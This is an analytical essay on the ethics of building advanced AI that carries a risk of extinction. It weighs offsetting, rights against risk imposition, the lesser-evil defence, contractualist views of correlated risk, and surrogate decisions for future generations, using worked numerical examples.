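The boater could run his extractor and stay at home. John and colleagues make a similar point about travellers, who could pay for the trees without taking the flight. AI builders have a better excuse, because superintelligence would be the source of both the danger and the protection. If only superintelligence could provide that protection, nobody could have the protection without the risk. This helps the netting argument, but only for protection that narrow AI, treaties or respirators could not provide more safely.

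However, when one choice both adds and removes risk, people may not subtract one from the other. *Offsetting Risks*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how American courts treat such choices. Suppose someone has to choose between a 10% chance of causing $5,000 of harm and a 10% chance of causing $4,000 of harm, and carelessly chooses the first. On average this does only $100 more harm, but if the harm happens, he has to pay the full $5,000. *Offsetting Risks* argues that courts should reduce the damages to reflect the risk he avoided, though he would still be liable for a careless choice.

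The timing of AI's protection weakens the netting argument. The extractor cleans the river even if the boat's toxin makes someone ill, but AI can protect people for centuries only if it doesn't kill them first. Estimates of total risk already include this possibility, but the timing also changes what the builders could say to their victims. The boater could tell a sick woman that he had taken as much poison out of her water as he put in, whereas the builders could tell the victims of an AI catastrophe only that a better outcome had been likely.

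The boater can also measure how much toxin he releases and how much he removes. Barry and Cullity judge risks by the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, so good intentions and a hopeful guess aren't enough. Ord's estimates for AI and for the other human-made dangers are too close, and much too uncertain, to show that AI would remove as much risk as it adds. Builders who rely on offsetting need far better evidence than these estimates, or a system so safe that the uncertainty no longer matters.

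AI builders' purpose may count in their favour. A boater carrying medicine to the town has a much better excuse than one out for fun, and people could build AI mainly to protect those it endangers. Some would also build it for profit or military power, but a boater who is paid to deliver medicine can still have the better excuse. The attributional baseline doesn't take purpose into account, which is a good reason to doubt that it settles whether building AI is wrong.

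If the townspeople need the medicine and no safer boat can bring it, the boater doesn't have to claim that he has offset anything. John and colleagues doubt that it counts as offsetting when the benefit is possible only through the harmful act, and suggest that the person is choosing the lesser evil. An advocate of AI who argues this way avoids their dilemma, but has to show that building AI is the lesser evil and that people may impose its risks on others.

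## Is a risk taken to prevent greater harm easier to justify than one taken for gain?

In a 1999 article about whether parents can wrong a child by having it, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin compared two ways of getting a broken arm. In one, a rescuer can save an unconscious woman from a worse injury only by breaking her arm. Most people think he should, even though he can't ask her first. In the other, a rich man has no way to contact the people on a neighbouring island, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each on them from a plane. He takes care, but one cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be better off overall and even glad it happened, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint against the rich man, whereas the woman has none against her rescuer.

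Many non-consequentialists think a risk taken to prevent greater harm is easier to justify than one taken for gain. Someone who is in pain or can't use her arm has to live with a condition she doesn't want, while someone who never receives $5 million can carry on with the life she has chosen. A rescuer who injures a woman to save her from a worse injury can also be almost certain she would have agreed, because nearly everyone prefers a small injury to a large one. People disagree much more about how much pain a fortune is worth, so a benefactor who injures people to enrich them is imposing his own view on them.

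Someone who judges acts only by their results will object that $5 million may be worth far more to the islander than an unbroken arm. That may be true, but the islanders lose nothing they already have if the rich man keeps his gold, while the woman will lose something if her rescuer does nothing.

### Which of AI's benefits prevent harm?

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) applies a similar distinction to existential risk. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm for a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, a driver can justify driving a little less cautiously than usual, though this slightly endangers pedestrians, if he is rushing a badly injured passenger to hospital to save her from chronic pain, but not if he only wants to make someone's pleasure more intense.

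Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war averts a greater harm, as the drive to hospital does. Making rich people richer is a pure benefit, and so are most new pleasures. But many of AI's promised benefits are harder to classify. Wealth that ends hunger prevents harm, and Knutsson points out that even entertainment may relieve boredom. A cure for ageing would prevent an enormous amount of illness and death, so Bostrom's case based on the interests of people alive today depends largely on preventing harm. But dying at 900 instead of 1,400 is less clearly a harm of the same kind.

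Preventing extinction both saves the people who would have died and allows future people to exist. Knutsson counts the deaths like any others, but he regards allowing future people to exist as a pure benefit at most, because nobody suffers from never existing. Advocates who want to build AI for the sake of trillions of future lives are therefore appealing mainly to a gain, while those who want to save later generations from living in a ruined world are appealing to a harm prevented.

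Knutsson adds that a good future and a terrible one would probably contain different people. Someone born under permanent AI rule couldn't console herself that she had once had a good chance of a wonderful life, because other people would have lived it. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

People who think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would end human history will reject this way of sorting the benefits. Knutsson, who doubts that anything has positive value, compares risking people's suffering for the sake of civilisation to sacrificing innocent people for national glory. The comparison is a little unfair, because a nation can usually survive without glory, whereas here the survival of civilisation is at stake, but that difference may not matter to the people who suffer.

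### Do people have a right not to face risk?

If people have rights against risk, that could explain why pleasure and profit are poor excuses for endangering them. Thomson (1990) argued in *The Realm of Rights* that people have a claim not to be harmed by others, even by accident. She imagines a man who flips a light switch when he gets home every night. One night, through an extraordinary series of coincidences, this badly burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks the man has infringed his neighbour's claim, though he isn't at fault. If flipping the switch would also have saved five lives, he could permissibly have caused a very minor burn, but not one that seriously and permanently disabled his neighbour.

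On Thomson's view, AI builders who caused a catastrophe would infringe the claims of everyone it hurt, however careful they had been. But they might be lucky and hurt nobody. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out, but the man still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of fun for the man could justify it, and a bystander would be justified in using force to stop him.

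An absolute right not to be exposed by others to any risk of harm would forbid even making toast, which carries a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this result. One is to limit the right to risks above some threshold. The other is to accept that people may sometimes infringe the right, as long as they owe compensation when they do.

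McCarthy (1997) argues in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that every risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10% chance of a given harm is as bad as a 1% chance of one ten times worse. An act has to do more good to justify a greater burden. A Sunday drive in the country may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road, and the driver's pleasure is enough to justify it. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. In normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

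But suppose the driver would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on his neighbour with a million-chamber gun. The risk and the benefit are the same as on the drive, yet the game seems clearly wrong. McCarthy suggests the difference may be that the player intends to endanger his neighbour and the driver doesn't. In Smith's reply, a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He doesn't want to endanger anyone and only wants breakfast, but it would still be wrong to play. AI builders don't want to endanger anyone either, but if Smith is right, that does little to excuse them unless they also have a good enough reason for the risk.

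A threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people have a right only against risks greater than 1 in 500,000. A man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. The risk is 1 in 600,000, so he infringes no right. A threshold also permits too much risk to large groups. In an example Smith takes from McCarthy, dumping a chemical in a pond exposes one neighbour to a 1-in-1,000 risk of harm, while dumping it in a river exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk each. If the threshold lies between those two risks, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, although dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

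Smith's solution is to measure risk in a second way, by how much explanation the harm would need. If the neighbour died in a toaster fire, people would ask what was wrong with the wiring and why nobody had put the fire out. If he died in a game of roulette, his death would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Adding more revolvers makes a death less likely but no harder to explain. Smith thinks people have a right against others exposing them to harms that would be a normal result of the act, meaning one that needs no special explanation.

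### A risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million

The three views have different consequences for AI.

| What people have a right against | AI risk of 1% | AI risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk (McCarthy) | Infringes everyone's right and needs a very large benefit to justify it | Infringes everyone's right, but a modest benefit could justify it |
| A risk above 1 in 500,000 | Infringes everyone's right | Infringes nobody's right |
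| A harm that would need little explanation (Smith) | Depends on how the catastrophe would happen | Depends on how the catastrophe would happen |

A 1% risk of death equals the risk from 10,000 of McCarthy's Sunday drives, or one every Sunday for 192 years. Few people would let a neighbour impose that on them for fun or profit. A one-in-a-million risk of human extinction amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. A company that wanted to run such a risk just to sell a better video game would struggle to justify it, even though most of its customers run a larger risk of dying on the roads every year.

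On Smith's view, developers can't justify a risk merely by estimating that its probability is low. Suppose they launch a system without being able to tell what goals it has, and put the danger at one in a million because most of the possible goals seem harmless. This is like choosing a revolver at random from a very large pile. Their launch would be more like making toast if a catastrophe could happen only when several independent, well-tested safeguards all failed. A low estimate is therefore a much better defence if it comes from understanding the system.

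However, Smith's test can be too lenient. He accepts that if fences and trespassing laws kept people away from the river, dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights, even if there were still a 63% chance that someone would get in and be hurt. Similarly, AI developers could add safeguards until any catastrophe would need a long explanation, while its probability stayed at 1%. Smith mentions that people could have both a right against probable harms and a right against harms that need little explanation. For AI, recognizing both rights seems much safer than relying on either alone, and a 1% risk of extinction would then infringe everyone's rights whatever the safeguards.

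It is also harder to compensate people for the risk from AI. *Morality and Risk* argues that people who permissibly impose a risk still owe compensation for it, often as a promise to pay if the harm occurs. Such a promise is worthless if the harm is extinction. Builders could pay people in advance, perhaps with a share of the profits, but they can't pay people who aren't born yet.

### Diverting a danger and creating one

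Thomson also thinks that someone may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a track with one. The single worker has a claim against this, but saving the five justifies infringing it. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem in 1967, described a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release deadly fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. The numbers are the same, but Foot thought the hospital may not make the gas. One possible explanation is that the hospital would create a new danger, while the person at the switch only redirects an existing one.

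Building advanced AI looks much more like the gas case than the trolley case. Builders would be creating the possibility of an AI takeover to make war and pandemics less likely, rather than steering an existing nuclear war towards fewer people.

A developer might reply that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, so the trolley is already moving and she is only trying to steer it. This would be a good reply if she could not slow the others down and was more careful than they were. But if several companies are each building AI because they expect the others to, they are together creating the risk that each uses to justify its own work.

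The worker on the side track and the patient in the other room were safe until someone decided to save the five. AI, by contrast, would add a new danger for people alive today, most of whom already face the risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A surgeon also adds a risk for someone already in danger when she gives a patient an anaesthetic to remove a tumour, and nobody objects that the anaesthetic is a new threat.

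The comparison with surgery works only for people whom AI makes safer. In the earlier break-even example, launching AI raised the total risk to a person with 40 years left to live. She is partly like the worker on the side track, because the builders raise her risk for the sake of people who will live longer. The comparison also works only if the patient has agreed to the operation or can't be asked.

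### A vaccine that sometimes kills

Vaccination combines several of these features. Suppose a disease kills one child in 1,000, and a vaccine prevents it completely but kills one child in a million. The vaccine is a new threat, and 999 out of 1,000 of the children it kills would otherwise have survived. Hardly anyone thinks this makes vaccination wrong. Each child is much safer with the vaccine, which prevents 1,000 deaths for every death it causes. So creating a new danger to stop an old one can be acceptable, even when the people it kills would probably have survived the old one.

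With the numbers from the first AI example, the disease would kill 20% of people, while the vaccine would kill 10% and leave the survivors with a 5% risk from the disease. In a city of a million people, 200,000 would die without the vaccine and 145,000 with it, including 100,000 killed by the vaccine itself. Everyone's chance of survival would rise by 5.5 percentage points. A doctor could reasonably offer this vaccine to volunteers, but it would be outrageous for the government to put it in the water supply.

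Since the vaccine makes each person safer, nobody can complain that the government sacrificed her for others. A person could still complain that the government took a 10% chance of killing her without asking. Officials could have asked her, whereas Shiffrin's rescuer could not ask the person being rescued. AI builders could also ask people alive today, but someone else would have to consent for future people. The complaint seems stronger when the risk is larger, because almost nobody would want a referendum on a one-in-a-million danger that prevented a thousand times as many deaths as it caused.

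### The lesser evil

When people can't consent, or refuse, someone who endangers them may still claim to be choosing the lesser evil. This defence accepts that the act infringes their rights, and claims that the act is permissible anyway because it prevents something worse. The act has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Greater harm averted.** The act prevents more harm than it causes.
- **Necessity.** No less harmful act would prevent that harm.
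- **Proportion.** The harm prevented is enough greater to outweigh the rights of the people the act endangers.

Advanced AI may fail the necessity condition if treaties, respirators or narrow AI could provide the same protection. The proportionality condition can also rule out an AI project, even one that lowers total risk. McCarthy writes that the good an act does has to be greater than the burden on the person whose right it infringes, and "probably much greater". In the example, AI adds 10 percentage points of risk and removes 15.5 points of risk from other catastrophes, which is roughly the ratio of killing two people to save three. Many people who would turn the trolley to save five people at the cost of one would not kill two to save three.

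Suppose the harm prevented has to be at least *k* times the harm risked. Using the earlier symbols, AI prevents *b* − (1 − *a*)*r* of background risk and adds *a*, so the highest acceptable AI risk is

*a* = (*b* − *r*)/(*k* − *r*).

| How many times greater the harm prevented has to be | Highest AI risk if other risks fall from 20% to 5% | Highest AI risk if other risks fall from 8% to zero |
|---|---|---|
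| Equal | 16% | 8% |
| 2 times | 7.7% | 4% |
| 5 times | 3% | 1.6% |
| 10 times | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The last column uses Ord's estimate of about 8% for the risk from human-made dangers other than AI, and generously assumes that AI would remove all of it. Someone who requires a risk to prevent five times as much harm as it adds, as in the trolley problem, should then reject any AI risk above 1.6%, far below Ord's estimate of 10% for AI.

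An advocate could object that a ratio of five to one is much too strict when the same people face both dangers. A patient would be foolish to refuse an operation that cut her risk of death from 20% to 14.5% just because the surgeon rather than the disease might kill her. This is a good objection for people whom AI makes safer, and a ratio close to one may be right for them. It is much weaker for older people, whose risk AI might raise.

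### Does it matter that the greater harm might never happen?

The five workers in the trolley case will certainly die if nobody turns the trolley, whereas nuclear war and engineered pandemics may never end humanity. In the example, they had a 20% chance of doing so this century. If AI caused a catastrophe, and the dangers were unrelated, there would be an 80% chance its victims would otherwise have got through the century. The builders could justify the risk to them only by saying that AI had been protecting them from something that probably wouldn't have happened.

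This alone doesn't defeat the lesser-evil defence. The AI catastrophe is also only probable, and nearly all the children killed by the vaccine would have survived without it. If builders must discount the harm they hope to prevent by its probability, they may discount the harm they risk in the same way.

But uncertainty weakens the defence when the two probabilities rest on poor evidence. Researchers can count how many children die from a disease and how many from a vaccine, but estimates of existential risk are mostly judgement. A builder who needs the harm prevented to be several times greater than the harm added can't establish that with estimates this rough, unless the AI risk is very small.

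A harm that may come decades from now also leaves time to prevent it in other ways. The person at the switch has seconds to act, so she can't look for a better plan. Governments that fear a pandemic in 2070 can build up their defences, watch whether the danger grows and still turn to AI later. D’Alessandro notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that people can usually reverse safety measures but can't undo human extinction. A pandemic that ended humanity in the meantime would be just as permanent. But if the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting a year carries a hundredth of the risk of launching a system with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

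## Could each person accept the gamble when everyone lives or dies together?

Contractualists ask whether any individual could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, so they compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them up. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed the view, imagined a worker in a television transmitter room getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should interrupt it however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as the worker.

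Everyone in this example knows who will suffer. Contractualists disagree about what to do when people know only the risks, as they would before launching AI.

### A vaccine that fails for a few children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates the disagreement with a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a permanently paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine doesn't work. Factories can produce only one of the two vaccines.

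Ex post contractualists judge by the harms people end up suffering. The riskier vaccine would fail for about 1,000 children, who would die. A child with a paralysed leg would have a weaker complaint than a child who died, so ex post contractualists seem to have to choose the vaccine that leaves every child with a paralysed leg.

Ex ante contractualists judge a choice by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) supposes that a life in full health is worth 10 units to a child, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The riskier vaccine is then worth 9.99 units on average and the safer one 8, so a parent who cared only about her own child would choose the riskier one. Frick argues that the right choice for one child is also right for a million children in the same position. Even if a child dies, the doctor can tell the parents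 that she did what was best for their child when she had to choose.

The ex ante view is more favorable to building AI. In the first AI example, building AI raised humanity's chance of surviving the century from 80% to 85.5%. If everyone shared equally in that improvement, nobody could complain that it had worsened their prospects. Someone might still be able to reject building AI if a safer system would give them similar protection.

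### Justifying each stage of a policy

Suppose a government wants to choose a few people at random and force them to take part in dangerous medical experiments. Before the selection, everyone might expect to gain, because each person would probably benefit from the research and avoid the experiments. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) describes how Frick rules out such policies with a "decomposition test", which requires each act in a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time of the act. The policy fails this test because, once the government has chosen its victims, it can't justify the experiments to them.

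AI projects also have stages, and the builders have to justify a launch to each person on the evidence available at that point. Suppose everyone would have accepted a project when it began, because the risk of catastrophe seemed to be 5%. If tests just before the launch indicate a 20% risk, the fact that everyone would have accepted the original plan doesn't justify launching.

But the test does little to stop a gamble with extinction at the same odds. AI builders don't single anyone out, the way the government has to pick its victims before it can experiment on them. Everyone has the same prospects until the launch, after which they all live or all die.

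### Objections to judging by prospects

Rüger objects that the ex ante view lets small harms to many people outweigh one person's death. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where to aim his shots. If the villain shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, thicker glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will slightly disfigure those hostages, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 units instead of 10.

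If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in that box. Letting the villain shoot at it is then worth 9.62 units on average to each hostage, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so an ex ante contractualist has to let the person inside die. With only 20 hostages, the same contractualist would have to save that person, although the harm to each individual would be the same.

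It is also hard to believe that finding out Zeta's name should decide whether she lives. Frick, though, thinks it can matter whether we know who is in danger. In one of his cases, a miner is trapped underground, and the money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 future miners from 3% to 1%. Making the mine safer would save two lives on average, but Frick would rescue the trapped miner because nobody else has as strong a claim. With 1,000 future miners and 20 expected deaths at stake, however, he accepts that contractualism goes too far and that the much greater loss of life should also count. Rüger complains that a moral theory isn't worth much if its defenders bring in other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

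Compensation is a further problem for ex ante contractualism. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Each person living under the flight path has a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. An airline could promise that sum to anyone it injures, or it could give everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both offers are worth 50 cents per person on average, so an ex ante contractualist can't explain why Jeb should get more than 50 cents, a result Endörfer calls callous.

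An ex ante contractualist could reply that people have a general duty to help someone who has lost an arm. But if that duty is generous enough to make up for the injury, Jeb no longer has a strong complaint, so an ex post contractualist can allow flying too. The ex ante view then loses one of its main advantages over the ex post view, which was allowing ordinary activities like aviation.

### A position in between

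Suikkanen judges principles by how people's lives turn out, but lets people complain about the risks they lived with as well as the harms they suffered. So the target of a game of Russian roulette can complain even if the gun doesn't fire.

In the vaccine case, a child who dies can complain about her death and about having faced a 0.1% risk of it. A child who gets the safer vaccine can complain about her paralysed leg and about having been certain to get it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, and the doctor should choose the riskier vaccine.

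Suikkanen doesn't settle how much weight that should be. He argues that some version of his view will match the correct principles, whatever they are. We can choose the weight that gives the right answer about vaccines because most of us already agree about vaccines. We have no such agreement about a gamble with everyone's life, so we can't use his view to decide whether the gamble is permissible.

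### Four hundred million deaths, or a chance of eight billion

The riskier vaccine works or fails for each child separately. The risk of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone is correlated, meaning that it would strike everyone or no one. Suppose that a disease is about to paralyse one leg of every person on Earth, and that either of two treatments would prevent it. With one treatment, each of the eight billion people has a separate 5% chance of dying, so the death toll would almost certainly be within 100,000 of 400 million. The other has a 5% chance of killing everybody and a 95% chance of killing nobody.

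| | Separate risks | Correlated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of deaths | 400 million | 400 million |
| Chance that somebody dies | Almost 100% | 5% |
| Chance that everybody dies | Almost zero | 5% |
| Ex ante verdict | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ex post verdict | Wrong | Permissible |

With Rüger's values, each person's prospects are worth 9.5 units with either treatment and 8 units with neither. An ex ante contractualist would therefore accept either treatment and have no preference between them.

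An ex post contractualist would reject the treatment with separate risks, because hundreds of millions of people would die to save others from a paralysed leg. The correlated treatment would probably harm no one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, argues that ex post contractualists should then discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that she isn't harmed. This makes her complaint only 5% as strong as a complaint about certain death, and weaker than a complaint about certain paralysis. So an ex post contractualist may take a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, even though they must refuse to kill 400 million.

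Steuwer finds the same problem with smaller numbers. He imagines three ways of averting a disaster, all of which give each of 40 million Californians a one-in-40-million risk of death. A giant roulette wheel would kill exactly one of them. Separate guns, each with a tiny chance of firing, would have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. A gas would almost certainly be harmless but might kill everyone. All three would kill one person on average. A death is just as bad for the victim however many others die with her, which suggests that the three options should be treated alike. But if complaints shrink with their probability, nobody has more than a trivial complaint about the gas. The ex post contractualist could add up 40 million trivial complaints, but then she would also have to add up the complaints of the football fans.

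Some contractualists, as Curran (2025) describes in *Longtermism and aggregation*, let complaints be added together only if each is serious enough compared with the complaint on the other side. On such a view, we might save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but never let the worker suffer to save the match. A 5% risk of death may well be serious enough to count, but adding wouldn't help in the treatment example. The same eight billion people face the risk and get the benefit, so adding would multiply both sides by eight billion.

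### Is either verdict credible?

People do have a reason to prefer the correlated treatment. With separate risks, someone with ten close relatives would have a 40% chance of losing at least one of them. With the correlated risk, the treatment would never leave her grieving, because she and her family would either all live or all die. A person who thought only of herself and her relatives might reasonably choose the gamble that risks extinction.

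The ex post verdict is still hard to accept, because it depends on the size of the group. In another of Steuwer's examples, a chemical would save every Californian from losing a finger but would give each a separate one-in-40-million chance of dying. If the state used it, somebody would probably die. Santa Barbara County has only about 450,000 residents, so if the county used it, the chance of a death would be about 1%. An ex post contractualist might therefore forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every county to use it, even though each person's risk would be the same.

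Both verdicts on the treatments also leave out much of what seems terrible about extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Extinction seems worse because nobody outlives them. After the treatment with separate risks, the 7.6 billion survivors could look after the orphans, carry on the work of the dead and stop anyone from using the treatment again.

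Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists can allow a risky activity if its victims receive enough compensation to make up for their injuries. Money can't make up for death, but it could at least support the victims' children. If everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation.

A contractualist could say that human extinction would be bad for reasons that don't belong to any individual. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, and Frick lets the total loss of life matter in the case of the miners. But if humanity's survival matters in itself, it also matters when the threat is a war or pandemic. Someone who believes that AI would raise humanity's chance of survival could use the same reason to defend building AI.

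### Doomed or unlucky

In Steuwer's own view, a victim's complaint depends on whether they ever had a chance of surviving. If a vaccine fails at random, the children who die are unlucky, but each had a good chance of surviving. If it fails only for children with a certain gene, those children are certain to die from the start, even if nobody can tell who they are, and Steuwer thinks each of them has a complaint about certain death.

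He supports this with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, where crews had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. They could have raised their chances to one in two by drawing lots and sending half the crews on one-way flights with more bombs and less fuel, but the base rejected the plan. The story may not be true, though it's easy to see why crews would have hated the idea.

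AI may be more like the gene than the random failure. If training has already fixed what a system will do once it has enough power, then launching it is certain either to kill everyone or to kill no one, and the 5% reflects only the builders' uncertainty about which. Steuwer's view doesn't apply neatly, because the doctor knows that some children carry the gene, while the builders don't know that anyone is doomed. But if the system did kill everyone, the victims would never have had a 95% chance of surviving it. This is a good reason to study a finished system before launching it, since there may already be a fact about what it will do.

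### People whose prospects get worse

Everyone in the treatment example has the same prospects, but people alive when AI is launched would not. In the earlier break-even example, launching AI raised the total risk of catastrophe from 3.9% to 5.4% for someone with 40 years left to live, so the builders can't justify the launch to her by saying it was best for her.

The older person's complaint doesn't settle the matter, because contractualists also have to consider who would be worst off without AI. Someone with 80 years left would face a 7.7% risk without AI and a 5.8% risk with it. Not launching would therefore add 1.9 percentage points to the younger person's risk, while launching would add 1.5 points to the older person's. On these figures, an ex ante contractualist should slightly favour launching.

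The result changes if we count years of life instead. An AI catastrophe would come at the start, so launching AI would shorten both people's lives by more than a year on average, and neither could complain if nobody launched it. But a woman born a century later could complain, because she would lose about 2.8 years on average without AI's protection, while the older person alive today would lose 1.3 years from the launch. Whether an ex ante contractualist should favour launching may therefore depend on whether someone who hasn't been born has a complaint at all.

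The older person may also have a stronger kind of complaint. Endörfer cites the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who distinguishes objecting to an act's effects from objecting to people being allowed to act that way. The older person could object to others gambling with her life for someone else's benefit, whereas the woman born later could say only that nobody had protected her.

The builders might try to compensate the people who face more risk. At the $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life, 1.5 percentage points of extra risk would cost $150,000 per person. Compensating half the world's people at that rate would cost about $600 trillion, roughly five times the world's yearly output.

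### Do future people have a standpoint?

In Scanlon's theory, an objection comes from a standpoint, which is a position that anyone might occupy, and from the reasons that people in that position generally have. It doesn't depend on who the objector is. His examples of such reasons include avoiding bodily injury and having control over one's own body. Whoever is alive in 2150 will want protection from pandemics, so we seem able to consider her complaint without knowing who she is or whether she owes her existence to AI.

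This works for people born under permanent AI rule, who would have a strong complaint, but not if AI kills everyone, because then nobody would be alive in 2150 to complain.

Some contractualists conclude that extinction wrongs people only through the pain, early deaths and psychological trauma it causes those who already exist. On this view, no individual can complain that millions of people were never born or that civilisation ended. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and this distressed nobody, humanity could die out without anyone being wronged.

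Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that such theories don't rule out a claim to come into existence. They use Derek Parfit's idea that existing can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. They add that accepting such a claim needn't mean treating it as equivalent to a living person's claim to a benefit. If this is right, an enormous number of possible people could object to a gamble with extinction, but they could also object to doing nothing. In the break-even example, launching AI raised humanity's chance of surviving for 200 years from 82% to 93%, so people who might live then would have reason to want the launch.

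Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, avoids this dispute by assuming that future people have the same kind of complaints as people alive today and that the future population's size is fixed. She still thinks their complaints are usually too weak to decide what we should do. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, she imagines a philanthropist who can either cure ten dying patients or pay for AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe for 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average but lower each person's risk by only one in two million, which she thinks is too little to weigh against a patient's claim to be cured. Curran thinks the ex post view gives the same answer because the risk is correlated. The research would probably save nobody, so each complaint has to be discounted accordingly.

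Curran admits that this reasoning can look absurd. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city of ten million people. It would be strange if the government had to cure one patient in a distant city instead of making the volcano safe. She replies that a programme to prevent many natural disasters can be expected to save somebody eventually, even if no single project can. This reply is hard to apply to extinction, because there won't be a series of extinctions to prevent.

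Her argument counts against building AI for the sake of posterity if each future person would gain very little. The woman born a century after the launch gained about 7 percentage points of safety, which isn't small, but only on the assumption that AI would still be protecting people by then. If there were a 1 in 100 chance of that, her expected gain would be about 0.07 points. The older person alive today would still take on 1.5 points of risk and would have a much stronger complaint.

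But the same reasoning is very permissive about small risks from AI. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives each of them only a trivial complaint, even though the expected death toll is 8,000. A contractualist who refuses to add up complaints would have to let builders take that chance for a fairly modest benefit to each person.

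## Can the present generation decide for posterity as a surrogate decides for a patient?

Contractualists ask which principles future people could reasonably reject, but future people can't reply, so someone alive today has to judge for them. Medicine handles a similar problem through surrogates, who decide for patients unable to decide for themselves, as a parent does for an infant. If the present generation is posterity's surrogate, it might have the authority to accept for future people a risk that nobody may impose on a stranger.

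Bostrom's comparison of AI with surgery encourages this thought. His patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live only several more months, and his daily risk of death is slowly growing. A bypass operation could kill him immediately, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which Hunt, Yampolskiy and others have used to describe building superintelligence. A roulette player starts out healthy and can at best stay healthy.

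Whether surgery or Russian roulette is the better comparison depends on how ill the patient is. Surgery is a fair comparison for people alive today, since almost all of them will probably die within a century. But humanity as a whole isn't ageing. Ord's estimates imply a risk of existential catastrophe from dangers other than AI of about 0.08% a year, and Bostrom puts a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death at about 0.07% a year. On these figures, launching AI for posterity's sake is like operating on a healthy 20-year-old to protect her from whatever might kill her later. Few surgeons would recommend an operation like that if it killed one patient in ten, especially if it was getting safer every year. Russian roulette isn't a good comparison either, because successful AI might protect people for centuries.

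In both comparisons, a person risks his own life. Bostrom's patient decides for himself, after considering how much risk he can tolerate, how much he cares about years far in the future and whether a better surgeon may become available. Someone else has to make these judgments for posterity.

### What would a surrogate go by?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two legal standards for surrogates. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate makes the choice the patient would make if she could. For example, if a woman refused blood transfusions all her life, her son should refuse one for her when she is unconscious, even if he would accept one himself. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what would be good for the patient, usually going by things nearly everyone wants, such as comfort, freedom from pain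 and the development of their abilities. Substituted judgment takes legal priority when there is enough evidence of the patient's wishes, because it respects her right to run her own life.

Substituted judgment works only for someone who already has values. A young child may not understand a medical explanation, but if she loves dancing, her parents can take that into account when they choose between treatments. A newborn has no such preferences to reconstruct, and neither does someone who will be born in 2300. We can guess that this future person will want to be healthy and free, but we have no idea how much risk she would want us to take for her sake, since even members of the same family disagree today about how much risk is acceptable.

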